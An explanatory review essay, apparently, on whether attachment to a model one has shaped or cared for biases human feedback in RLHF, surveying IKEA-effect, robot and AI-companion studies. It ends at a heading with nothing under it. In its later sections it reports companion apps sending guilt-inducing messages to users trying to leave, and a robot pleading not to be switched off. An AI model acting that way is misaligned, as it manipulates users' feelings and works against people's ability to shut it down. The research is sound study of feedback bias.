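# Attachment to a model one has trained as a source of bias in human feedback

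## How human feedback is collected, and who could become attached

Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons, corrections and rewards that people give to a model's behavior, and that developers use to train or evaluate the model. The people who give this feedback are called raters. Some raters have also put work into the model they judge. People often value what they have built, taught or cared for more than outsiders do, and a rater who feels that way about a model may overlook its faults.

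Someone might spend several weeks shaping an assistant. She tells it how to address her, corrects it when it suggests recipes with meat, and keeps rewriting the file that holds its notes about her. A friend who is thinking of using the same assistant then asks her whether it behaves well. She has more experience with it than anyone else, but it is also partly her work, so she may find it hard to admit that it gives poor advice.

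Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had twelve people in the UK each help to build an AI agent during an hour-long interview. The agent was supposed to answer questions about household energy as they would. Participants corrected a written description of themselves, tried the agent on three scenarios and refined it where it got them wrong. In a final survey, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell also put new scenarios to the participants and, separately, to their agents. Some agents took the same side as their human every time, and at least one almost never did. The participants did not see that comparison. Fell offers several explanations for the gap between the participants' ratings and how well some agents matched them, including the IKEA effect, which is people's tendency to place a higher value on things they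 made themselves.

### From a judgment to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for training a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a second model, called the reward model, to those preferences. The reward model can score any output, so it replaces the human raters during training. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

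Raters usually make pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two outputs. They often answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers tend to reduce the answer to a win or loss. The winning output can still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one. Developers also collect ratings of single outputs, such as a score from one to five or a thumbs up, but Lambert reports that they mostly train on comparisons.

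When a rater compares two outputs from a model they are fond of, the fondness raises their opinion of both and largely cancels out. It can still affect the choice if one output sounds more like the version the rater is used to. If the rater instead scores outputs one at a time, nothing offsets the fondness, and they can give all of the model's outputs higher scores.

In direct training, by contrast, one person watches one agent, perhaps a character in a simple game, and rewards or punishes it move by move. That person sees the agent change within minutes and knows whose signals changed it. In RLHF, each judgment is combined with many from other people and affects the language model later, through the reward model. The raters may never learn what effect their judgments had. Some annotators could still see a model change, because developers prefer judgments on outputs from a recent version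 of their own model. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, so an annotator who stays for the whole contract could see several versions of one model and might notice it getting better.

### Who the raters are

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe one such operation at OpenAI. Hundreds of contractors read prompts from real ChatGPT users, summarize what they think each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

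Unlike the Lily contractors, some workers do not know which product they are improving. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer with the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with the data company Mercor after AI had automated much of her previous work. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer, and each task took several hours. Her managers called the AI developer "the client" and never named it. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

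These workers' judgments have the most direct path into training, but it is hard to see how anyone could form a bond with a model under these conditions. Katya enjoyed the work because she found the model interesting to deal with, the pay was good, and it felt like a real job, but two days is very little time to grow attached. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes one contractor who "felt no joy in the work", and another who either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that this workforce includes laid-off professionals and underemployed writers, and resentment seems at least as likely as affection in people who think they lost their careers to AI.

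Annotators raise a weaker concern, which is familiarity with a model rather than emotional attachment to it. A person who reads one model's prose for weeks might come to regard its habits as the mark of a good answer, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether repetitive labeling shifts a rater's own preferences. Outsiders can rarely check whether this happens. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's reports on its Gemini models did not state how much preference data was collected or describe specifically how the company screened or trained its labelers.

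Ordinary users also supply feedback, mostly by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used these clicks as an additional reward signal in training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and it also looks at them when it tests a new version on a small number of users before a full release. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user clicks either button, and may train models on it.

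Most people who click a feedback button have invested little in the assistant, but someone who has confided in it every evening for a year could quite plausibly be attached to it. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes it difficult to tell whether a thumbs up reflects a good answer or the user's attachment, although the stored conversation does include any custom style the user had set.

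The person who customizes an assistant has the strongest reason to become attached to it. *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (Battelle, March 2026) remarks on the enthusiasm in China for "raising lobsters", a nickname for running a personal agent with the software OpenClaw. Such an agent keeps its character in text files. *SOUL.md*, a web page signed by an agent called Clawd, says that each session starts afresh and loads its context from those files, and that long work with one person adds "an identity shaped by relationship". The owner's corrections accumulate in the files and do not change the underlying model.

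An owner's good opinion of an agent mostly affects how much access the agent gets to email or money, and what the owner tells other people. It reaches a developer's training data only if the owner clicks a feedback button or agrees to share conversations. Some people who "raise a lobster", meaning run one of these agents, may also not be attached to it. On September 1, 2026, 钛媒体's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* described the craze as long past. The most enthusiastic owners may have stayed, but attachment does not seem widespread.

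Developers and testers are few, but they have put the most work into the model. Lambert writes that training a language model often takes a team of tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars. Attachment is plausible after months on one model, though salaries, shares and reputations would also bias people in its favour, even without attachment. These people decide which reward signals to use and how to weight them, and they advise on whether a model is ready. At OpenAI, internal experts spend a good deal of time talking to each new model before launch, which the company calls "vibe checks". Such judgements are uncertain, and a post on Interconnects describes how a developer can feel they are talking themselves into a verdict, good or bad.

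Closeness to a model does not always make people lenient. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, then began to withdraw it within days. The insiders were more critical than the users, but this is only one case, and looking for faults was their job.

### Attachment, ownership, trust and liking

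Attachment in the strict sense is an emotional bond with a particular system. An attached person seeks the system out, feels distress at losing it and wants to protect it. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it, and an engineer can feel this about a model she does not enjoy using. Trust is a readiness to rely on a system. People trust a bathroom scale but would readily replace it with a better one, whereas an attached person would hesitate. Liking requires even less, since one charming conversation can produce it.

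Studies often measure one of these and do not test the others. Fell's participants came to trust agents they had shaped, and some may have felt that the agents were theirs, but the study did not test whether anyone would miss one. Ratings can also change when raters have not shaped the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that a single video, which changed what raters believed an agent could do, significantly shifted their preferences about its behavior. A trainer, meaning a person whose own effort shaped the model, may therefore rate it highly because she believes it is very capable, even if she is wrong about its abilities and feels no affection for it.

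### What counts as bias

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, so identifying it requires something to compare the judgment with. That can be an objective check, such as whether an answer is correct, or a blind rating, made without knowing which model, or whose model, produced the output. If a trainer gives her assistant's answers an average of eight out of ten, but gives the same answers an average of seven when she does not know where they came from, her bias is one point.

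Random error tends to cancel out when there are enough labels. The contractor who spoke to Cox illustrates both random error and bias, since choosing at random adds noise, while deliberately choosing the worst response adds bias, though certainly not from attachment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic for raters under strain, and the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. If a fifth of the labels come from people who have become 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same way would not reduce this shift. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a shift in a working system.

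Apparent noise in feedback can also be systematic bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful then flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so averaging had not cancelled the careless annotators' influence.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes labeling mistakes from differences in taste, where no single preference is correct. For example, one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. The woman with the customized assistant may rightly prefer it to every other because she shaped it to her needs. If she says it suits her, she is not mistaken, even if nobody else would agree. But claims that it gets its facts right or would refuse a dangerous request can be checked. Her friend's question,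 whether the assistant behaves well, mixes the two kinds of claim, as do many rating forms.

Fell points out that people's views on unfamiliar subjects shift with context, so even in a careful comparison, the participants' later answers were not a fixed standard for judging the agents. Raters' tastes, otherwise harmless, also become a problem when a developer trains a model for millions of people on the preferences of a few. That problem is one of representation, though, and would arise even if every rater judged perfectly by their own standards.

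### The links that must hold

Attachment can corrupt a model, or a decision to release or withdraw one, only if four things happen: investment creates attachment, the attachment distorts judgment, the distortion enters the recorded feedback, and the feedback changes the model or the decision. Any of these steps can fail. A teacher can be fond of a pupil and still mark the exam fairly. An owner can greatly overrate an agent but never give feedback on it. A biased rating can reach the developer but have very little effect compared with other reward signals, including feedback that AI systems now generate in place of people. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

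Different links also tend to hold for different people. Contract annotators directly influence the reward model but have little reason to care about it, while the owners of customized agents have strong reasons to care and almost no influence. Users fall in between. One devoted user's clicks barely affect the total, but if many users are attached to the same model, their errors point the same way and do not average out. The whole chain is easiest to imagine for developers, because a few of them can decide a release without their opinions being diluted by those of many other people.

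Misplaced trust or a sense of ownership could start the same chain of effects as attachment, so biased ratings alone would not prove that anyone had formed a bond. Evidence for one step in the chain also gives little support for the next. For example, Fell's participants approved of agents whose answers often differed from their own, but no developer trained a model on that approval or released one because of it.

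## Why people overvalue what they helped to make

Fell suggested that the IKEA effect, in which effort creates attachment, might explain why people thought so highly of the energy agents they had shaped. The term comes from *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), in which participants assembled storage boxes, folded origami and built small Lego sets.

### Boxes, cranes and Lego

In the first experiment, 52 people at an American university either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Each person then bid on the box and bought it if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price. This procedure gives people no reason to bid more or less than the box is worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and inspectors bid 48 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for inspectors. Norton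 and colleagues deliberately chose a dull object. Nobody could customize the box, and few people would want to show it off, so neither a better fit nor the admiration of friends easily explains the higher bids.

The origami experiment had 106 participants. Some folded a crane or a frog from an instruction sheet and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Other people, who did not know who had folded the paper, bid 5 cents for the same cranes and frogs. A third group bid 27 cents for origami by two experienced folders. Norton and colleagues conclude that the amateurs saw their own work as similar in value to the experts' work, but the design does not support this conclusion because the amateurs never bid on the experts' origami.

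To check whether people bid high only because they wanted to keep a souvenir, Norton and colleagues had another 14 students fold cranes, bid on them, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. Their own bids averaged 19 cents and their guesses 21 cents, so they seemed to expect others to value the cranes as highly as they did. In such a small group, failing to find a difference between bids and guesses is weak evidence that there is none. But the average guess was about four times the 5 cents that outsiders had offered in the main experiment.

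The remaining experiments tested whether the work has to succeed for people to overvalue what they made. In one, 118 students worked in pairs with Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some students received a finished set, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each student then bid on their own set and on their partner's, and the higher bidder got the set. Students who had built a set and left it assembled bid 84 cents for their own and 42 cents for their partner's. The gap was much smaller, and not statistically significant, for students who had received a finished set (32 cents against 26) and for those who had taken theirs apart (43 against 29).

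In the last experiment, 39 people worked on a storage box, and the experimenters stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid an average of $1.46, and the others bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues take this to mean that labor raises value only when it succeeds. The box evidence is less convincing than the Lego evidence, because an unfinished box is also slightly worse to buy. The samples were also small, and bids varied a lot. Builders in this experiment bid nearly twice as much as builders in the first.

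It is unclear how this applies to an AI assistant, because correcting an assistant's notes has no definite end. Someone who keeps doing it may feel that she has succeeded each time the assistant stops making a particular mistake, or she may feel that the job is never done.

### How well the effect has held up

Other experiments have mostly found the same thing. The original team repeated the result with a Lego car in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012), where builders bid $1.20 and non-builders bid 57 cents. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) also found support for the effect, using bracelets that people wove themselves.

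*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined the results of 45 studies that measured how much people valued something they had made or designed. On average, makers valued the object 0.57 standard deviations more than the comparison group did. However, studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and a statistical correction for this reduced the figure to 0.38. With an effect of that size, the average maker values the object more than about 65% of non-makers do, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference is real but modest, and much smaller than the fivefold gap in the origami bids might suggest.

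The results also differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. More than half of the 45 studies let people customize the object, which may have made it suit them better. Pelled found almost the same average effect with and without customization, which suggests that a better fit is not the main cause. The evidence is less clear for digital objects, where the effect was 0.63 with customization and 0.29 without it, and the second figure was not reliably different from zero. An assistant that someone has shaped is both digital and customized, so the larger figure is the relevant one, but bias is also hardest to separate from a real improvement in fit in that case.

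The clearest failure to find the effect comes from finance. In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) had 496 people in the United States build an investment portfolio online. Participants adjusted the weights of assets until the risk and return matched a target. Only one solution was correct, so they could not customize anything. They then stated the lowest price they would accept for this portfolio and for a second one that they had not built. They owned both and saw the same kind of information about each.

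In an experiment by Brunner and colleagues, the typical participant felt "moderately attached" to the portfolio they had built and "slightly attached" to the other. Yet participants valued the two almost identically, at 124.13 and 124.30 units of the experiment's currency. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and their sample was large enough to rule out a premium of more than about half a percent for the self-built portfolio.

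The study's design may have weakened the contrast between the two portfolios. To keep them comparable, Brunner and colleagues put the same assets in both and changed only the final mix of asset classes, so participants had done much of the work even on the portfolio that was treated as not their own. They still said they felt more attached to their own portfolio, but this attachment did not affect the price.

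### Why making something might raise its value

Norton and colleagues began with effort justification, the tendency to value something more after working or suffering for it. Pelled describes a classic 1959 experiment in which the psychologists Aronson and Mills put women through an initiation before letting them join a discussion group. The more embarrassing the initiation, the more highly the women rated the discussion, although they all heard the same dull discussion. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having made an effort for nothing, so they relieve the discomfort by deciding that the result was good.

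Effort cannot fully explain the Lego result, however. The students who built a set and then took it apart did the most work but bid about half as much as those who left their set standing.

Mochon and colleagues argue that people value what they have made because it shows they are competent. In the experiment with the Lego car, they asked participants how proud they were of the car and whether they planned to show it off. The builders' higher scores on these questions, but not their better mood, statistically accounted for their higher bids. Participants answered these questions after bidding, though, so some may have felt proud because they had just put a high price on the car.

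A second experiment is more persuasive because it changed how much people needed to feel competent. Before seeing a storage box, some students wrote about their most important value, an exercise meant to make people feel secure about themselves. Others wrote about a value that mattered little to them. Among the students who wrote about the less important value, builders bid 72 cents for the box and non-builders bid 46 cents. Among those who wrote about their most important value, builders bid 49 cents and non-builders bid 58 cents, so the IKEA effect disappeared.

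Mochon and colleagues also found that 58% of people who had just struggled with hard math problems wanted to assemble a bookcase themselves, compared with 33% of those who had solved easy ones. If competence is the cause, an engineer who is anxious about her abilities might overrate her model more than a confident colleague would. However, the storage box result was only just statistically significant, so relying on it heavily would be unwise.

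Another explanation is psychological ownership. *Owning what one did not make*, an article on creative work with AI, lists three ways people come to feel that something is theirs: controlling it, getting to know it well, and putting something of themselves into it. The woman who spent weeks rewriting her assistant's notes has done all three.

The IKEA effect is related to the endowment effect, in which people ask a higher price for something they own than others would pay for it, even if they had no part in making it. Someone who buys a ready-made assistant could show the endowment effect but not the IKEA effect, which requires having helped to shape the assistant.

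Norton and colleagues argue that the endowment effect does not explain their results. They point out that the students who took their Lego apart had handled it for longer than the other builders but bid less. The students who received a finished set are probably better evidence. They did not bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's, so being assigned a set was not enough to produce a clear preference for it.

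Psychological ownership has more support. Pelled compared 13 studies and found that the IKEA effect was larger in those where making the object had produced a stronger feeling of ownership. The studies also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the feeling raised the valuations.

In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood directly tested the effects of effort and ownership by having children stick foam pieces onto a toy monster, then rate it alongside an identical one made by the experimenter. Five- and six-year-olds raised their rating of their own monster more than their rating of the identical one, but three- and four-year-olds showed no reliable difference. For the older children, moving a monster around a board game or drawing one did not have the same effect as building one, so handling the toy and paying attention to it do not explain the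 preference.

To test whether effort mattered, Marsh and colleagues gave some of another 128 children all ten pieces of a monster to attach and gave the rest a half-finished monster with five pieces left. The children then divided gold coins between toys to show how much each was worth. Those who attached all ten pieces did not value their monster more than those who attached five. To test whether ownership mattered, Marsh and colleagues told 64 more children that they could not keep their monster and it would go on the wall with the others. These children still valued their own monster above an identical one, and the gap was not significantly smaller than among children who could take theirs home.

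Some children had to exchange the monster they had built for a ready-made one as a reward, and the children in these groups also valued their new monster above its copy. So either making something or owning it can be enough for children to overvalue it.

These results count against the simplest versions of both explanations, but other versions could still be right. Building a monster in the first experiment was fun and took less than a minute and a half, so attaching ten pieces may not have felt like much more work than attaching five. *Visualizing the IKEA effect*, a brain-imaging article, cites work by Shmueli and colleagues in which valuations did depend on how difficult the assembly was. A child who has to leave her monster on a museum wall may also still feel psychological ownership of it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that people come to treat the things they make as part of themselves.

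Language models are the work of teams, and Norton and colleagues expected sharing the work to weaken the effect. Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022) tested this in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* with 128 British and Indian children who worked in pairs. Half of the pairs built one toy together, and in the other half each child built their own. Children in both groups and from both countries valued their own creation above an identical copy. Two children building a toy are very different from a company with hundreds of engineers, but the result shows that sharing the work need not remove the effect.

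None of these explanations fits all the evidence, and the portfolio experiment is a problem for all of them. Its participants said the task took considerable effort, they were proud of finishing it, and they felt attached to the result. If effort, pride and attachment were enough to raise a valuation, participants should have valued their own portfolios more highly, but they did not.

### Robots, images and algorithms

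A robot, unlike a storage box, can respond to the person who built it. In *Psychological importance of human agency*, Sun and Sundar (2016) asked whether people think better of a robot they set up themselves. According to Penn State's *Some assembly required to boost robot ratings*, some of the 80 students added a battery to a small desktop robot and set up its programming software, while the others watched a researcher demonstrate the set-up. Each student then spent five to ten minutes getting the robot to speak greetings and dance.

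Students who had set up the robot tended to rate both it and the interaction more highly. Sun and Sundar attribute this to a sense of ownership and accomplishment. But students who found the set-up too difficult gave lower ratings, so hard work can also make people like a machine less. A trainer who has had to correct the same mistake many times may likewise rate the model lower.

Sun and Sundar measured how difficult each student had found the set-up, rather than assigning some students to a hard set-up and others to an easy one, so a student who disliked the robot for some other reason might have remembered the set-up as harder than it was. The higher ratings from students who had set up the software themselves may also have been partly deserved, because those students had more practice with the robot and their interaction with it may have gone better.

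*The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 174 participants in Germany made images with an AI system. Participants valued the images more when they had put more effort into making them. This task is closer to how people use AI now than assembling parts is, because the effort goes into directing a system. But a person who works longer on an image may also end up with one closer to what they wanted, so valuing it more is not necessarily a mistake.

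Building a robot may also change how people relate to it. In *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had 40 people spend about 45 minutes assembling dog-shaped Lego robots, either alone or in pairs. Participants answered questions about their empathy for the robot before and after. Their scores for cognitive empathy (imagining how another sees things) rose from 16.6 to 18.9 on a scale from 6 to 30. Affective empathy, an emotional response to another's feelings, did not rise significantly. Whether people built the robot alone or in pairs made no difference.

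Tsumura and Yamada did not include a group that spent the same time with a finished robot. Participants also watched their robot move after building it, which might have raised their scores even if someone else had assembled it. Tsumura and Yamada also mention a study by Wald and colleagues in which customizing a chatbot had no direct effect on how much people trusted it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied a much smaller kind of involvement. People chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. They were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and it mattered little how much they could change them. They were also more likely to believe, correctly, that the algorithm was better than they were, and their forecasts improved because they relied on it more. A little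 control can therefore make people judge a system more favorably and also more accurately, if they were too suspicious of it to begin with.

### From a higher price to a worse judgment

A bid reflects both what someone believes about an object and how much they care about having it, and most of these studies do not separate the two. A person who bids more for a box she has built may agree with everyone else about how sturdy it is, just as a father might refuse to sell his daughter's clay mug for fifty dollars even though he knows that it leaks.

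| Study | What people made | Measures of price, liking or feeling | Measures of a belief that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton and colleagues | Boxes, origami, Lego | Bids, liking | What other people would bid (14 students) |
| Mochon and colleagues | Lego cars, boxes | Bids, pride, mood | None |
| Marsh and colleagues | Foam monsters | Smiley faces, choice of favorite | Possibly the coins, since the toys were identical |
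| Brunner and colleagues | Investment portfolios | Selling price, attachment, decisions to sell | Expected payoff and risk |
| Sun and Sundar | Robot set-up | Ratings of the robot and the interaction | Possibly part of the same ratings |
| Tsumura and Yamada | Robot dogs | Empathy | None |

The origami students made the clearest mistake, which was about other people's tastes. They thought that others would offer about 21 cents for their cranes, when outsiders had offered 5 cents for similar ones. They did not necessarily misjudge the cranes themselves, since a student could see that the wings were crooked and still expect others to find the crane charming. Norton and colleagues did not ask anyone how well the cranes were folded.

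The portfolio experiment has the best measure of quality, because a portfolio's value depends on what it will pay. Brunner and colleagues asked participants what they expected each portfolio to be worth a month later, and how far off that estimate might be. Participants were more attached to the portfolio they had built, but they gave similar answers for the one they had not. After hearing that a portfolio had gained or lost money, they also made similar forecasts for both and were about equally likely to sell either one (36% and 38%).

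A likely reason is that participants could see how good the portfolios were, because Brunner and colleagues showed them a chart of each one's possible payoffs. The students who folded cranes had no such guide. *Owning what one did not make* points out that people use effort as a sign of quality mainly when quality is ambiguous. This would fit both results, but the experiments differed in so many ways that it remains a guess.

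If this explanation is right, a trainer should have little trouble judging whether her model added two numbers correctly. She would be more likely to misjudge whether its advice was wise or its tone was kind. Raters often have to make judgments like these, usually without a chart of payoffs to consult.

Sentiment can also affect human feedback when the rater holds no false belief. If a form asks the father to rate the mug from one to ten, he may give it a nine because he loves it, even though he would probably say yes if asked whether it leaks. Whoever reads the form will take the nine as a rating of the mug's quality.

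## What caring for virtual pets, robots and animals does to judgment

People can also grow fond of things they did not make, if those things seem to need looking after. The Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet popular with children in the 1990s, came ready-made, so the IKEA effect cannot explain why children cared about it. A Tamagotchi died if its owner neglected it for long enough. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) write in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that these deaths distressed the children who had looked after the pets. They cite a 1997 account but give no sample or measurements, so it is unclear how many children were distressed, or for how long.

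Children probably became attached to virtual pets mainly because the pets depended on them. A pet declined unless someone pressed its buttons, so each child had a duty that nobody else was likely to carry out. The pet's responses made this duty rewarding, because the child could see that feeding or cleaning had an effect. A name distinguished the pet from thousands of identical ones, and after a few weeks the child had a history with it that a replacement would lack. A child could become attached in this way without the pet feeling anything, and without believing that it did.

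A chatbot can offer all of this, and it can also say that it needs care. Knox and colleagues quote a Reddit post from about 2022 by a user of Replika, an AI companion app. The user knew the companion was a program but had come to think its existence depended on their conversations, and worried about what would happen to it if those conversations had to stop. Other Replika users have reported feeling guilty about deleting an account or leaving it idle. Some companions make this worse by sending messages that say they are hurt or afraid.

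### Robot dogs, vacuum cleaners and bomb disposal

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions*, analyzed 6,438 posts from online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They found that 75% of participants wrote about AIBO as technology, 60% wrote as though it had mental states, and 59% described a social rapport with it. The first two groups overlap, so at least a third of participants wrote about AIBO both as technology and as something with a mind. Participants seldom said that AIBO deserved respect or had rights.

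People who join a forum about a robot dog are likely to be its keenest owners, so the percentages are weak evidence about other buyers. The posts are also hard to interpret. An owner who writes that the dog is sulking might believe it, or might just find this the easiest way to describe a robot that has stopped moving.

People can feel some affection even for a vacuum cleaner. According to NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Jodi Forlizzi compared households that used a Roomba, a robot vacuum, with households that used an ordinary stick vacuum. The two cleaned about equally well, but only the Roomba changed people's routines. Some owners named their Roomba and talked to it while it worked. One woman called hers Manuel and said it had a personality. Forlizzi attributed the difference to the Roomba's ability to act on its own.

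Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, also studied Roomba owners and found that those who felt close to the robot enjoyed cleaning more. Their attachment also seems to have helped them tolerate its unreliability. People can tolerate a fault and still notice it, though, and an owner who happily frees her Roomba from under the sofa every morning probably knows how often it gets stuck.

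Misjudging a robot could do more harm in a war. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) individually interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams about the robots they worked with every day. According to University of Washington Magazine, all of them regarded the robot as a tool but still struggled with how to interact with it. University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that they felt frustration, anger and even sadness when they lost one. They told Carpenter that their attachment did not affect their performance.

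Carpenter was less sure, and wondered whether attachment might compromise outcomes on the battlefield. Some operators also felt that the robot was an extension of themselves, which could have a similar effect. The soldiers' own assurances are weak evidence, because someone whose fondness had swayed a decision might not notice. But Carpenter's worry is not evidence that attachment did sway decisions. Mission records might help, for example if they showed that operators waited longer before sending a favorite robot towards a bomb.

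### Mistreating a robot and switching one off

Laboratory experiments make it clearer what triggers these feelings. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people two videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. In one, a person treated it kindly, and in the other, a person tortured it. The forty volunteers heard Pleo purr and babble when it was shown affection, and cry and choke when it was abused, according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*.

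The torture video increased participants' physiological arousal. After watching it, they reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and expressed concern for the robot. Some had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand and others had never seen it, but this made no difference. The crying seems to have been enough to upset strangers. Ten minutes is not long enough to form much of a bond, though, so the experiment cannot show how someone would react after caring for Pleo for a year.

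In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) measured what people did as well as how they felt. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and then answering its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants, the robot joked, talked about its coming birthday and said it looked forward to carrying on. With others, it kept to the task and just confirmed their answers. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot throughout.

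Afterwards, a voice on a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged about half of them not to and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Those who switched it off anyway took an average of 10 seconds to try, compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot stayed silent.

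The robot's earlier friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left it on. People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the decision, but they did not hesitate longer. People hesitated longest when the businesslike robot pleaded, taking 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds when the friendly one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's emotional outburst puzzled people because it had shown no feelings until then.

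Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. A few thought the choice was theirs, wanted to see what the robot would do next, or feared doing something wrong. Nobody gave the robot's skill at planning a week as a reason. These people may have judged its abilities accurately and left it on out of pity.

Such reluctance can be weak. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and others in which every participant obeyed instructions to give a robot the maximum electric shock, although many felt uncomfortable. In another, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to. But Bartneck's team also found that people took three times as long to switch off a robot if it had been agreeable and made intelligent suggestions during a game. Good performance may therefore also make people reluctant,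 which would make it hard to tell attachment from a reasonable wish to keep a useful machine.

None of these experiments tested whether looking after a robot makes people think better of it. Kim, Park and Sundar (2013) came closer in *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction*, where 60 college students either cared for a Nao robot or received care from it. According to Penn State's *Robot mom would beat robot butler in popularity contest*, some students helped the robot calibrate its eyes, while for others the robot acted as an eye doctor, examining their eyes and suggesting ways to improve their vision.

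The students who received care trusted the robot more and were more satisfied with the relationship, apparently because they felt they benefited more from it. They also had a stronger sense that they were dealing with a social being, which seems to explain why they rated the robot as more intelligent and more humanlike.

This finding counts somewhat against the idea that caring for a machine leads people to overrate it. But Kim, Park and Sundar did not include a group that neither gave nor received care, so giving care might still have improved the students' opinion of the robot, though less than receiving it did. A robot that conducts an eye examination also looks more capable than one that needs help with its own eyes, which could explain some of the difference. And a single calibration involves no history and little dependence, unlike weeks of looking after a Tamagotchi.

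### AI companions that give care and seem to need it

AI companions combine both roles. In May 2026, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argued that people become attached to companions because the companions seem to care for them, and then feel obliged to care for the companions in return. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* sets out the argument, which uses four markers that psychologists look for in attachment between people:

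- Proximity maintenance means wanting to stay close to the other, physically or psychologically.
- Separation distress is the upset that follows when the other is lost or unavailable, and some users' resistance to the withdrawal of a chatbot may be an example.
- A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort under stress.
- A secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to get on with the rest of life.

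De Freitas finds evidence of all four among users of AI companions. In a study of 14 Replika users, for example, people made the companion part of daily routines such as lunch or bedtime, and might talk to it for hours. In another study, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives, which suggests that most raters of ordinary assistants don't have this kind of attachment.

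De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirming and unlikely to reject anyone. They also appear to have emotions, so users can start to feel responsible for them. Companies that earn money from the time people spend in an app have a reason to encourage this. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them sent emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to leave, such as messages that made users feel guilty for going. The pleading robot in Horstmann's laboratory used much the same tactic.

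People can become attached to a companion without enjoying it more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials with 3,532 people, adjusting a model's internal activity to control how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking models appealed to people immediately, but less so over four weeks. Over the same period, signs of attachment grew, and people became more likely to say that they would seek out AI companionship in future. Someone in this position might rate the companion lower every week and still be upset to lose it.

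Most of the research on robots and companions has recorded closeness, distress or reluctance, and has rarely tested whether carers accurately described what the machine did. Friedman and colleagues, for example, studied how AIBO's owners talked about the robot in posts. They had no record of its behavior to compare with the posts, so they could not tell whether the owners were right about how often it responded to its name.

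### Lame dogs on a placebo

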